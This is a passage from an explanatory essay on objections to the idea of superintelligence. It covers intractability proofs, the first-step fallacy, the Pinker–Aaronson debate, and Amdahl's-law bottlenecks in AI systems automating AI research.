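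In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues accept that thinking may be computation, but use a mathematical proof to argue that no practical method can guarantee a program that behaves like a human. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations, can use any learning method, and only has to find a program that picks human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance. Even then, they argue, the computing required grows beyond anything that could exist as situations become more complex.

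Michael Guerzhoy objected later that year that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about what the data could be like. The proof requires the learner to cope with patterns of behaviour that need not resemble anything people do. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, we can infer little about the patterns that occur from a result about every possible pattern. A proof about people would have to define human-like behaviour exactly and show that real learning methods are badly suited to it, and nobody has done that.

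The theorem is also about imitating people. AlphaZero plays better than any grandmaster without having learned to play like one. A proof that machines can't reproduce human behaviour wouldn't show that they can't get better results by other means. None of these arguments could rule out superintelligence unless it required the full set of human capacities.

### Whether AI is moving along a continuum

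The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a more cautious objection, without relying on anything being impossible. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she warned against assuming that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Hubert Dreyfus called this assumption the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. People hailed Deep Blue, then IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, then the language model GPT-3 as first steps towards general AI.

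A monkey trying to reach the moon could climb taller and taller trees and seem to make steady progress until it ran out of trees. The comparison fits Deep Blue, because another 100 Elo points would have brought it no closer to holding a conversation. If common sense or good judgement also requires a different approach, as reaching the moon requires a rocket, rising test scores may not indicate when machines will have it.

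The comparison fits recent systems less well. Nobody can tell in advance whether two abilities will improve together, so the test is whether progress on one brings progress on others. Language models have improved at translation, programming, mathematics and everyday reasoning together. Their best score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also rose from almost zero to well over half within six months, even with the standard software. These gains look more like progress towards broader ability than a dead end. But they don't show that every capacity will improve with the others, since GPT-5 got better at mathematics and reasoning but still scored zero for long-term storage.

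Good's argument also avoids this objection in one respect, because it requires only that machines become good enough at one activity, not that there be a continuum from chess to wisdom. But Mitchell's warning then applies to that activity, since being very good at writing code may not be a step towards being good at research.

### Whether "superintelligence" means anything

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks the idea of superintelligence is confused. In an exchange with Aaronson, published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he defends the factor *g* as a way of comparing people but says it's irrelevant to AI. He compares it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may tend to have better sound systems, but nobody could learn how engines work from the rating, or build a "supervehicle" by extending it upwards. If superintelligence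 meant a very high IQ score, he adds, we would have had it since the 1970s, when simple programs could remember strings of digits far better than any person.

Pinker thinks "superintelligence" groups together abilities that have nothing in common except that we can imagine them all being greater. He compares it to "superpower", which anyone can define as flight, X-ray vision and great strength, and would recognise in Superman. Real machines fly, see with X-rays and lift enormous weights, but each uses its own technology, so calling these abilities superpowers explains nothing about any of the machines.

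Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, replied that a concept is coherent if we could recognise an example of it, even if none exists yet. His standard for superintelligence is an intellect that surpasses the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. He sees no reason why physics would forbid such an intellect. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited energy supply all restricted the human brain, and it didn't evolve to do advanced mathematics.

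Aaronson also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations, and asks why anyone would expect one machine to have such different abilities. General-purpose computers now do all of these things.

This is the best reply to the comparison with superpowers, because it gives a real case in which one mechanism supports abilities that seem unrelated. It also supports Pinker a little, because a computer needed a new program for each new ability, such as playing music. Language models are a better example on that point, since one training process gave them many abilities that nobody programmed separately.

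Pinker also asked why anyone would pay to duplicate an entire human being, when it's hard enough to build a tool that does one thing well. His example was driving, which had proved much harder to automate than he expected. Aaronson thought this was a question of timescale, and that the best self-driving cars were already nearly as safe as human drivers. Pinker's question is a stronger objection to the claim that superintelligence requires every human ability than to superintelligence itself. If nobody wants a copy of a person, companies will build whatever abilities are useful and may never build others.

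### How one slow part limits the whole

A machine without some human capacities might still improve quickly, unless the work that needs those capacities holds everything else back. Computer designers have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and machines can do 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. That part then takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if the machines did their part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never be more than five times as fast.

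| Share of work that speeds up | Ten times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Small gaps in what machines can do therefore matter a great deal once the machines become fast. Increasing their share of the work from 95% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from 20 times to 100 times, and making the machines faster without closing the gap achieves much less. The slow part also takes up a larger share of the total time, rising from 20% to 71% in the 28-day project. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks in this way, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

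The formula assumes that researchers go on doing the same mixture of work. They would probably do more of whatever had become easier, for example by testing 1,000 designs in simulation instead of thinking hard about which three to build. That would make the limit less strict. But experiments in AI need scarce computing power, and faster researchers would have to share the same machines.

Even if a bottleneck limited the speedup of research to fivefold, progress could still be far faster than today's. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. If research ran 3.6 times as fast and didn't get harder, the yearly factor would be about 50. Research would almost certainly get harder, so the real gain would be smaller.

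Better AI might also ease the bottleneck by taking over more of the work, which would speed up research again. Genewein and colleagues explain that growth whose rate rises in this way would in theory become infinite in a finite time. In real systems, shortages and other frictions slow growth long before then, and the curve flattens into an S. AI research has only begun to be automated, and nobody can say where its curve will flatten.

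### Machines that do AI research

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of AI research. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could differ, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and a share of work isn't necessarily a share of time. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, and it has a commercial interest in how capable Claude appears. The sharp rise is probably more reliable than the exact figure, if the company rated both months in the same way.

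Independent evidence suggests that the bottleneck may lie outside engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't simply have remembered the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

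Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may judge work harshly when it takes a different approach from their own. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if engineering and research judgement are partly separate capacities. It's also the pattern that matters most for Good's argument, which depends on machines being able to do all of AI research, not just the programming.

Genewein and colleagues list much more impressive achievements, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Machines can check most of these results. A proof checker can confirm each step of a proof, and a converted program can be run against its tests. Some of the listed work contributes directly to AI, such as faster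 ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers on which neural networks run. Such progress could continue for a long time without good research judgement, as long as plenty of problems remained whose answers machines can check.

### Which gaps people or tools could fill

A missing capacity is less of an obstacle if something else can supply it:

| Possible gap | What could fill it | Where it could still cause delays |
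|---|---|---|
| Lasting learning | Notes, saved records, further training | Skills that are hard to put into words |
| Noticing unstated requirements | Automatic tests, a second model, human checks | Plans whose mistakes show up late |
| Handling physical objects | Technicians and robots | Laboratory work, but not mathematics |
| Research judgement | Experienced researchers | Most open-ended research |
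| Subjective experience | Volunteers who describe theirs | No task that anyone has identified |

Research judgement looks like the most serious of these gaps. It affects every stage of a project, is hard to test automatically, and few people have it. A lack of common sense could cause similar trouble, since common sense affects nearly everything, but the best models now do almost as well as attentive people on at least one careful test of it. Physical skill matters a great deal in biology but very little in software, so a lack of it is unlikely to hold up the process Good described.

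Machines also have advantages that could make up for some gaps. Engineers can copy a trained system and its memory, then run thousands of copies that share what they learn. A person who is slightly better at research than one copy may not be better than all of them together. But copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so they may all overlook the same unstated requirement. Machines' ability to exchange huge amounts of data might even cause a gap. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence, who argues that people have to form deep, simplified models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. Machines may never need to form such models. Training on human writing seems to give them many of our simplifications anyway, though it's unclear whether it gives them enough.

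Relying on people limits how much a machine can speed up work. By the bottleneck formula, if a person has to check everything the machine does, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, the whole process can never be more than ten times as fast. Relying on people also affects whether the machine counts as superintelligent. A system that needed people to judge its research could transform science, but it would be worse than them at judging research. If that skill matters in most domains, the system would not be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition until it, or a machine it had helped to design, could also do the judging.
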